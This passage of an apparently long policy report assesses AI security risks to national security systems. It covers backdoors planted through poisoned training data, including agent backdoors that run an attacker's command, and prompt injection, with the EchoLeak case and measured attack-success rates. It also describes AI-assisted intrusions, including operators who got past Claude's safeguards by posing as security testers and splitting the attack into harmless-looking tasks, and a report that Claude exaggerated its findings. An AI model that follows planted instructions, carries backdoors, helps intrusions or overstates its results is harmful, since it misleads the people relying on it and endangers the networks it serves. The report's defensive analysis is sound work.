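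Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This evidence undermines one recommendation in the NSA's sheet, published five months earlier. The NSA suggested adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them, but Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference in that situation. Training on clean data after the model has seen the poisoned examples may work better. In another of the team's experiments, this slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

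The figure of 250 does not apply directly to military systems. The researchers assumed that the poisoned documents had already reached the training set, and they did not put their models through realistic post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Gibberish would be a serious problem in a warning center, but producing it is much simpler than searching for secret files and sending them to someone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about data theft and adds that even the largest model the researchers tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The figure is also of little use for assessing image classifiers, which learn from different data in a different way.

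### Tests of more harmful backdoors

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an AI agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on data that included the poisoned text, then post-trained them on entirely clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on software changes, and stated as fact that a certain command belonged with a certain trigger. The command downloaded a program from the attacker's website and ran it.

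The backdoor survived all three stages of post-training. When the trigger was a file path containing the name of an AI company, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. It did so even with paths that were not in the poisoned documents. A trigger made of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models did about as well on them as clean ones.

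These results required poison to make up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-character trigger worked on just 1.4% of prompts. So a backdoor that takes a harmful action can survive realistic training, but in this experiment ten times 250 documents produced only a weak one.

Other 2026 experiments also suggest that no single number of poisoned examples applies to every backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in an agent through fine-tuning. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. As in the 250-document study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), by contrast, about 90 examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. The trigger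 was the length of the input, which leaves no suspicious word or symbol for a filter to find. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted simple preferences, such as for Boeing over Airbus, and found that fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the effect in larger models. Their smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

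This may be because the preferences had no trigger. Fine-tuning may correct a general opinion but not a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Neither group trained a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so the size of the risk in the models that agencies are most likely to buy is uncertain.

Defenders may have a fair chance against simple triggers if they have good examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) finds that a defender needs about as many examples to learn to recognize a trigger as an attacker needs to plant it. But the defender's examples were correctly labeled to show which inputs set off the backdoor, and an agency that has just bought a model would not normally have those labels.

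### Model files, software and hardware

NCSC-NZ's supply-chain sheet divides the supply chain into five parts: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

Model serialization attacks are possible because some file formats can hold program instructions as well as weights. An attacker can add malicious code to a useful model and post it on a sharing site, and the model will still work as described for anyone who downloads it. According to the sheet, researchers found in 2025 that such files were still getting past the sites' security checks. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not look, and reassemble them later.

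File formats that store only weights largely prevent code from running when a model is loaded, but they do not stop backdoors, which are in the weights themselves. An agency could therefore scan a file, find no malware and still install a model that mislabels launchers.

The software around the model is vulnerable in more familiar ways. AI systems use many libraries (packages of ready-made code), and one compromised library can affect every system that includes it. In 2024, one published AI library contained hidden software that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Other attackers give malicious packages names that look like those of popular ones. Several major AI libraries have also had serious flaws, some of which could let an outsider run code on the machine. On an NSS, that code might have access to the same classified reports as the model.

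AI hardware needs its own drivers and firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and attackers can tamper with both. The sheet describes most of these risks as similar to those of conventional hardware. It gives case studies for data, models and software but none for hardware, so the threat to hardware is harder to judge.

Third-party services include cloud storage, outside development and complete AI systems that a supplier runs for its customers. An attack may reach a customer through a break-in at the supplier or one of the supplier's own suppliers, or through equipment the customer shares with others. The agencies also warn of security gaps where nobody has settled who is responsible.

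A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular cryptographic key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, so an agency can detect a model that someone replaced or altered on its way from the developer. But the signature would still be valid if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, or if an intruder had altered the model just before the developer signed it. NCSC-NZ cautions that these checks compare a file with its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

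The NSA also wants developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. A developer could honestly certify this even if the data contained poisoned material that nobody had discovered.

### Networks with an air gap

Agencies can isolate a classified network with an air gap, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This blocks some of the attacks. On an isolated network, the agent in the experiment by Hu and colleagues could still issue its command, but the computer could not reach the attacker's website. Malware hidden in a model file could not send stolen reports over the internet. The attacker would also have trouble finding out whether the attack had worked.

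But an air gap cannot protect training that took place elsewhere. The developer of the analyst's model trained it on public text before anyone copied the weights onto the classified network. Any backdoor from that training would cross the gap inside a file the agency had checked and approved. Reese and colleagues explain that organizations that acquire models can often see little or none of the original training data, and that no single organization can realistically vet all the outside data and models it uses.

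The trigger does not need a network connection. It could be a common file path or a long document, either of which might turn up in routine work. An adversary could also place a trigger in material it expects the United States to collect, since intelligence agencies deliberately bring foreign documents, messages and images into their systems. For example, a yellow square on the roof of a launcher would reach the classifier in an American satellite image.

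Many backdoors can do harm without a network connection. A classifier that labels a launcher as a truck does harm once an analyst believes the label, and a language model that produces gibberish during a crisis is useless whether or not the attacker can see the output. Backdoors that steal information depend much more on a connection out of the network, so an air gap protects confidentiality better than it protects integrity or availability.

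Isolating a network gives the most protection to models that an agency trains entirely inside it, on data the agency has collected and labeled itself. Outsiders cannot easily alter that data once it is inside, although insiders still can. If the agency fine-tunes an outside model on its own clean data, an existing backdoor may remain. An agency that later discovers the backdoor cannot count on repairing the model. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely, without harming normal performance, as an unsolved problem. Any copy of the model on another isolated network will have the same backdoor.

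## Attacks on AI systems in use

A model without a backdoor can still be attacked once it is in use. The attacker does not need access to the training data, and may only have to repaint a missile launcher or write a document that the model will later read.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) provides a standard vocabulary for these attacks and sorts them by the damage the attacker intends and the access the attack requires. The table below follows that scheme but adds the theft of a model's weights, which NIST leaves to conventional cybersecurity.

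| Attack | What the attacker does | What it harms | What access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evasion** | Alters an input so that a classifier gets it wrong | Integrity | Control over something the model will observe |
| **Prompt injection** | Places instructions in material that a model reads | Integrity, confidentiality or availability | A way to add or change that material |
| **Information extraction** | Gets a model to reveal its training data, instructions or documents | Confidentiality | The ability to ask it questions |
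| **Copying by queries** | Uses a model's answers to build a similar model | Confidentiality | The ability to ask it many questions |
| **Weight theft** | Copies the file that holds the weights | Confidentiality | Access to a machine that stores the file |

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input just enough to make the model misclassify it. The attack can work even if nobody has tampered with the model or its training data. In a digital image, the change can be too small for a person to notice, so an analyst would still recognize a launcher in a photograph that the classifier labels as a truck.

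Attackers who have the model's weights can calculate the most effective change to an input. Those who don't can query the model and see how its outputs vary, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also train a substitute model, find a change that causes an error in it, and try the same change on the target. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. An adversary would have trouble querying a classifier on a classified network, so substitute models are probably the greater danger there.

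An adversary can change the objects that appear in an American satellite image but cannot edit the image itself. Physical changes can be enough to mislead an AI system. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that misled facial recognition systems and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. A pattern painted on a launcher would have to work from different angles and distances and in different light, which makes the attack harder than altering an image file.

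Criminals have mostly used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently, some by people wearing masks. Researchers studying a commercial detector of phishing pages found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that the detector could not classify confidently. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using mathematical optimization. An agency that tested its launcher classifier only against optimized patterns could therefore miss a likelier problem, such as a tarpaulin covering the launcher.

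### Extracting information

Models memorize some of their training data, and large language models can repeat passages of it word for word. An attacker who already knows part of a text can usually recover more of it. Researchers extracted fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence and letting it continue. An insider who had seen the first line of a classified report could try the same method on a model fine-tuned on that report.

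A model can also reveal secrets without repeating any text. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a foreign government determined that one of its own messages was in the data, it would learn that the United States had intercepted it. Property inference reveals general features of the data, such as the share of photographs that show one type of launcher. Such features could hint at what the intelligence agencies are looking for.

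Other attacks try to extract material that the tool gives the model while it is running, including the developer's hidden instructions and any documents the tool has retrieved. Researchers used a small set of standard questions to recover more than 60% of the hidden instructions for some combinations of model and data. A user may also be able to get the full text of a document by asking for it, even if the developers meant the model only to summarize it.

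All of these attacks normally require querying the model, which on a classified network takes an insider or an intruder with a working account. An air gap keeps outsiders from querying the model, but it doesn't stop an analyst who is cleared for the network but not for every report the agency used to train the model. If the agency later moves the model to a less secret network, any secrets the model has memorized will move with it.

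### Copying a model

Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker the model itself, but an attacker can also imitate a model by querying it many times and training another model on its answers, which AI developers call distillation. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that queries cannot recover a model exactly, and that even reconstructing a functionally equivalent one can take an impractical amount of computation. But an attacker may be satisfied with a copy that gives similar answers on the subjects they care about.

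Attackers often copy a model to prepare for other attacks. With the weights on their own machines, they can calculate evasion patterns, test prompt injections and search for memorized text without appearing in the agency's logs. Limits on the number of queries make copying harder, but determined attackers with enough resources can get around them.

How much an agency loses to model theft depends on where its model came from. If it uses a model that anyone can download, an adversary already has the weights. If it rents a commercial model, an adversary can probably query the public version. In both cases, the secret part is what the agency added by fine-tuning the model on its own data. Mass querying would be conspicuous on a classified network, where agencies know who holds each account, so theft of the model file is probably the bigger concern. An insider could copy the file, or an adversary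 could recover it from a crashed drone that carried a classifier.

### Why language models follow planted instructions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Suppose an analyst asks an AI tool to summarize an intercepted memo. The tool joins the developer's instructions, the analyst's request and the memo into one sequence of text, and the model generates its answer from the whole sequence. If the memo contains the sentence "Leave out the second battalion," the model has to infer from context that the sentence belongs to the memo, not the request.

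Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally strict way to separate instructions from data. Developers can put markers around outside text and train a model to give priority to its user, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction. Training the model to ignore every instruction in a document isn't a workable solution either, because users often legitimately ask for help following a manual or answering the questions in an email.

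NIST calls this attack indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from jailbreaks and other attacks by the person using the system. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user, who may never see the planted text because attackers can hide it in a part of the document that people don't normally look at.

A planted instruction can damage integrity by making a model leave a source out of its summary. It can damage availability by making the model carry out a long, pointless task before every answer, or breach confidentiality by making it send private data to an outside address.

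### Why agents raise the stakes

An AI agent's software uses the model's output to choose and run other programs, then feeds the results back to the model for the next step. One planted sentence can therefore influence a series of actions. An agent that manages email could spread the attack by sending the same message to everyone in the user's address book.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal private data, but removing any one of them prevents the theft. People want agents to have all three, however. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers, look things up in the user's files and send replies.

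EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can draw on a user's emails, files and chats. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an attacker could have made Copilot send out private data with a single email, without logging in or getting the victim to click on anything. The email got past several of Microsoft's protections, including a filter built to detect prompt injection. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public that June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it, and nobody has found evidence that criminals or spies used it, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit in the sense that it affected a real product.

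EchoLeak shows the risk of relying on access permissions. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot follows strict rules about which files each user may open. Those rules did not stop the attack, because the attacker's instructions reached an assistant that was already working with the victim's permissions. The same could happen on a classified network if a document containing malicious instructions got in. An air gap would stop the data from leaving, but an assistant following those instructions could still copy secrets to somewhere on the network where people without the right clearance could read them.

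Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, though what the attack shows about AI is less clear. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarizes the company's account of a campaign that began in June. In September, the hackers tricked an employee into opening malicious software during a fake recruitment process. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to reach the systems that authorize payments. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The sister of North Korean leader Kim Jong-un denounced the accusation as a provocation.

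Binance called the AI tool "compromised", which could mean that the hackers used prompt injection, stole a password or gave the tool orders from an employee's account. The security executive Ori Segal considered the tool the new element in the attack and said the other steps did not require language models, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. The case is therefore good evidence that an internal AI tool can help intruders move from one computer to the next, but weak evidence about the danger of prompt injection.

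The hackers got into Binance through software that employees had downloaded from the internet, a route that an air gap would close. But they used the AI tool after they were inside, and an insider or intruder on a classified network could do the same with an agency's tool that had similar powers. Some national security systems are unclassified and connected to the internet, and Binance is a closer comparison for those.

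### How often prompt injection succeeds

Attack success rates measured in 2026 range from less than 1% to 99%, mainly because researchers count different things. Some report the share of single attempts that succeed, while others allow repeated attempts and report the share of tasks on which at least one succeeds.

For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from the 2025 generation. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

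Even a 0.5% success rate leaves a risk from repeated attempts, because successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant pace throughout the contest. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5 after about 140 tries. However, participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while real attackers usually know much less.

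Newer models resist old attacks better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that by fall 2026, attacks reused from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then tested whether the problem was close to being solved. They had 16 AI agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and revising their injections up to 320 times. Each attack tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, a user asked to book a tutoring session, and the attack succeeded if the model also recorded a set of vital signs.

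Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the attack in 66% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted it in 10%. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three models whose weights anyone can download, resisted it in only 1%. This matters to agencies that want to run a model on their own isolated machines.

These results may overstate the risk to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses that Google places around its Gemini models, and a model may be less wary of a harmless action than of a dangerous one. But resistance also depended heavily on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted at least 96% of the time when weaker models planned the attack and had 150 tries, but the figure fell to 87% when a second copy of Gemini 4 Argon planned it. An agency's model could therefore become easier to attack as better attacking models become available, even if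 the agency's model stays the same.

Other tests also found that persistent attackers succeed more often. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded against seven web-browsing agents on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the injection and make up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised about 20% of agent runs on average across a range of models.

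### When the analyst has to read hostile documents

An adversary can plant instructions, or the trigger for a backdoor, in documents that an AI reads. A company can reduce this risk by keeping text from untrusted sources away from its AI, but an intelligence agency has to read its adversaries' documents.

The most obvious use would be to corrupt the analyst's summary. This requires no connection out of the network and no agent with special powers, and it seems easier than making a model do something unrelated. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on a standard set of agent tasks. With up to three tries against GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks that pursued an unrelated goal succeeded 2.3% of the time, while attacks that made the requested task come out wrong succeeded 32.4% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 1.5% and 7.5%. An instruction about the subject of the user's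 request probably looks less out of place than an order to send an email.

*BrowseSafe++* shows a similar difference. Revised injections against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks where the goal was only to change the answer, but on 8% of those where the agent had to change something in an application. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested industrial documents such as product specifications, attacks that falsified content succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task.

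The adversary will rarely see the analyst's summary, which is a serious handicap because it then cannot tell whether an injection worked or revise one that failed. In that respect, its attacks are more like the fixed injections in *BrowseSafe++*, which seldom succeeded. But it can test injections on the public version of a commercial model if it knows or guesses which one the agency uses. It can also plant differently worded instructions in hundreds of documents. Some wording may work on several models, since Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that succeeded across model families and in 21 of their 41 scenarios.

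Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit their effects, for instance by using several models with different permissions. An agency could have one model read the intercepted memo with no access to other files and no ability to send messages or run code. That model would pass a short list of names, dates and places to a second model, which could search the agency's reports but would never read the memo. This would make it much harder to steal anything with a planted instruction, but the list could still be wrong because the first model could leave out the second battalion.

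Comparing the work of two different models would catch some of these errors but not all, since attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of the tasks in *BrowseSafe++*. However, the researchers tailored the injections to each agent, whereas an adversary would need a single document that fooled both of the agency's models in the same way.

The analyst can also check the summary against the original, which is practical for one important memo but not for 10,000 routine ones. A reasonable compromise is to let the tool suggest which documents to read first and have people read the important ones in full. A planted instruction could then make the tool rank an important document low, so someone would also have to read a random sample of the low-ranked documents.

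## Attackers who use AI against national security networks

Attackers can use AI against an agency that doesn't use AI itself. This threat affects every NSS, including a military message network with no AI component, but President Biden's 2024 order on "malicious exploitation" probably did not cover it.

### How AI speeds up an intrusion

An intruder usually begins by looking for machines and services that might have a weakness. After finding one, the intruder writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the weakness) to get onto one machine. From there, the intruder collects passwords, moves to more valuable machines and looks for data to copy. Much of this is repetitive searching and testing, which AI agents can do continuously on many targets at once.

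Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of such an attack. In September 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, found that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored was using Anthropic's programming tool to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

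Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value, while a person spent five to twenty minutes on the task. People still chose the targets and decided which data to take.

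Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The attackers mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude and did not name the victims, which makes the 80% to 90% figure hard for outsiders to verify. The campaign is more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since.

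### Less time to patch

A software company that releases a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program. This comparison used to take skilled labor. Google's threat analysts reported in November 2026 that attackers increasingly automate it and then attack servers that lack the patch, according to Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). A rule that allows several weeks for patching made more sense when attackers also needed weeks to write an exploit.

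Defenders will probably have more patches to install as well, since AI also helps researchers find flaws. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects organizations to face a rush of updates, many of them critical.

On 10 June 2026, CISA changed the deadlines for US civilian agencies to fix software flaws. Under *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on whether the public can reach the machine, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also check for signs of a break-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. This is sensible because few agencies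 have the staff to patch everything in three days.

CISA's directive does not apply to NSS. NSPM-12 requires NSS to match or exceed the requirements that a June 2025 executive order set for other federal systems. CISA issued its deadlines a year after that order, in a separate document, so agencies cannot assume that the deadlines apply to NSS. The Committee on National Security Systems could adopt similar deadlines, and the NSA Director could issue an emergency directive for an urgent flaw.

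CISA's formula would also fit some NSS badly. The public cannot reach an air-gapped classified network, so many of its flaws would probably qualify for a longer deadline. That is reasonable if the attacker is on the internet but not if they are already inside the network. Staff also have to carry each patch across the gap and test it, and a faulty patch on a weapon's computer could do more harm than the flaw it was meant to fix. For these systems, limiting which machines can communicate may be more practical than patching in three days.

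### Attacks that investigators observed in 2026

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools. Attackers had used it since at least August against organizations in government, defense and other sectors, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. The program let people with little expertise attack several targets at once. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies continued to spread.

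CISA followed on 30 November with an alert about ARTEX and similar tools. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It did not give the number of incidents or name the agencies affected. Neither account describes a breach of a classified network, but agencies might well keep one secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often these attackers reach NSS.

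The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded the same month that AI extends the reach and impact of traditional attacks. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives two examples from industry reports. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign. The lack of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, helped the attacker get into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. In June, investigators found that another attacker had built a laboratory in which AI agents tested malware against different security products to learn how to avoid detection.

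Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) explains that automated attack tools currently tend to favor speed over stealth, so defenders can look for sudden bursts of activity. However, Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in the article, pointed out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system can still take an hour. CISA therefore advises organizations to decide in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. The decision to contain an attack could be hard on a military network, because disconnecting a system may stop the mission it supports.

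### The UK laboratory result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing confidential research. Unlike in earlier tests, its designers did not plant a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models received only a goal, administrative control of the research section, and devised new techniques to reach it.

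Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000, so an adversary could afford many failures. In April, the best model had completed an easier, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts.

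The conditions favored the models in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict cyberattacks in the public versions.
- The machines ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to its warnings.
- A setup error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines, although they still had no passwords.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it worked poorly in the simulation.

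The setup error turned the exercise into a test of what an attacker can do once inside the network. This is still relevant to NSS because anyone defending a classified network already has to plan for a disloyal employee. AISI also cautioned that few company networks lack cloud services, as Zero Energy did, but some isolated government networks may resemble it more closely.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. A security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable team. But he urged organizations to fix flaws within hours, not days, and thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

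Safeguards may not keep this ability from attackers for long. The FBI found that people using ARTEX mostly ran it with Chinese models, which were cheap and put up little resistance when attackers presented their work as security testing. AISI expects models anyone can download may match the cyber skills of the two OpenAI models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026). A foreign intelligence service may not have to wait for them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to develop models with similar cyber abilities in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already.

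### Whether ordinary security should come first

Many officials conclude that agencies should put ordinary security ahead of AI-specific rules. CISA said that new AI tools increase attackers' speed and scale but do not change their techniques or the flaws they exploit. The NCSC handled 337 incidents in the year to August 2026 and observed no AI use that had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped much of the February campaign that GAO described.

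The NSA took this approach in its information sheet *Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene*. Announcing the sheet on 3 September 2026, the NSA (2026) said that attackers use AI to automate intrusions and benefit from unpatched systems, weak authentication and poor configuration. The sheet ranks countermeasures by effectiveness and groups them in tiers from 0 to 3. Tier 0 covers the most basic measures, such as inventories and patching, according to WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026). Later measures include continuous monitoring and segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

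The NSA wrote the sheet particularly for people in the Department of War and the defense industry who manage NSS, and warned them not to rely on these measures alone. An agency that stopped after Tier 0 would remain vulnerable to "living off the land", in which an intruder uses legitimate programs already on the network. Patching does little against this, so defenders need monitoring to detect unusual use of those programs.

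Critics of putting ordinary security measures first reply that AI components give attackers entry points those measures miss, such as poisoned training data and planted instructions. Baidwan (2026) argues in *NSPM-12* that agencies can no longer treat adopting AI and governing cybersecurity as separate projects, and that neglecting AI-specific risks will harm them when it matters most. He is a former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security who now works for a company that develops AI-driven security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, which could be exploited without a stolen password, supports his concern.

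In April 2026, the NSA and allied agencies also published guidance on AI agents, which Edwards (2026) summarizes in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*. The guidance covers risks from agents' privileges, design and behavior, among others. The agencies recommended managing these risks within existing security frameworks and denying agents broad access to sensitive data. Limiting access reduces the damage from a misled agent, just as it does from a stolen password, but it would not stop a planted instruction from corrupting a summary.

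The case for putting ordinary security first is strongest for the many systems that have no AI, and it rests on far more evidence from real attacks. It also holds for systems with AI, since an intruder with an administrator's password can copy a model's weights however carefully its developers trained it. But the incident figures describe past attacks, mostly on organizations unlike intelligence agencies, so they are weak evidence of how often adversaries will target AI components as these become common in NSS. The UK result also suggests that strong settings and protective software may no longer be enough without people or systems ready to respond.

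An agency may add AI to a network that had none to defend against faster attackers. GAO found that generative AI helps defenders detect flaws and analyze network traffic, but also gives attackers more to target. Its policy options include requiring a person to approve consequential actions by AI security tools and keeping a simpler system or manual procedure in reserve. Human approval would reduce the speed for which the agency bought the tool. The agency could let the tool isolate an ordinary workstation immediately but require a person's approval before it disconnected a warning center.

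An attacker's AI agent needs a model to direct it, and on an air-gapped network it cannot reach one over the internet. The attacker would have to smuggle in a model and find a machine powerful enough to run it. It may be easier to use an AI tool that the agency has already installed, as in the Binance theft. The agency therefore has to restrict what such a tool can do before connecting it to the network, even if much of the agency's ordinary security work is unfinished.

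## Kinds of minimum requirement and their binding force

Whether an agency must restrict an AI tool before connecting it to a classified network, or is only advised to, depends on who wrote the rule, what form it takes and whether anyone may make exceptions.

### What makes a requirement a minimum

A minimum requirement is one that every system in its scope must meet unless an authorized official grants an exception. For example, logging each program that an AI tool's model calls is a minimum requirement if tools without logs are not allowed to run. If the NSA only recommends logs, they are a best practice, and an agency can omit them without breaking a rule. If a department promises to have logs on all its tools by 2028, it has set a target, and tools without them can run in the meantime.

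A tailored control is one that the owner has added or adjusted for a particular system. For example, the analyst's tool might need a person's approval before it sends a message, while a launcher classifier that cannot send messages would not. Owners can also remove controls, so a control in a baseline is not necessarily a minimum. The duty to record each departure from the baseline is a firmer minimum.

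### What requirements demand

The simplest requirement is a prohibition. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress banned certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Officials can easily enforce a ban on a product they recognize, but a contractor could fine-tune a DeepSeek model and sell it under another name. Bans on a use can be vaguer. President Trump forbade national security agencies to use AI to "embed ideological bias", and two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a model does.

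Other requirements specify a safeguard, such as requiring agencies to load only model files that cannot contain program code. An assessor can check this in minutes, and it blocks an attack that criminals already use. But a file can meet the requirement and still have a backdoor in its weights. Lists of safeguards also go out of date, because attackers usually change their methods faster than officials revise the lists.

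An agency can instead require a process, such as testing every new version of a model before installing it. This suits a technology that changes quickly, since testers can improve their tests without waiting for a new rule. The usual failure is that staff complete the steps without learning much. A team could put the same 500 harmless questions to each version, file the results and miss a backdoor that none of the questions triggers.

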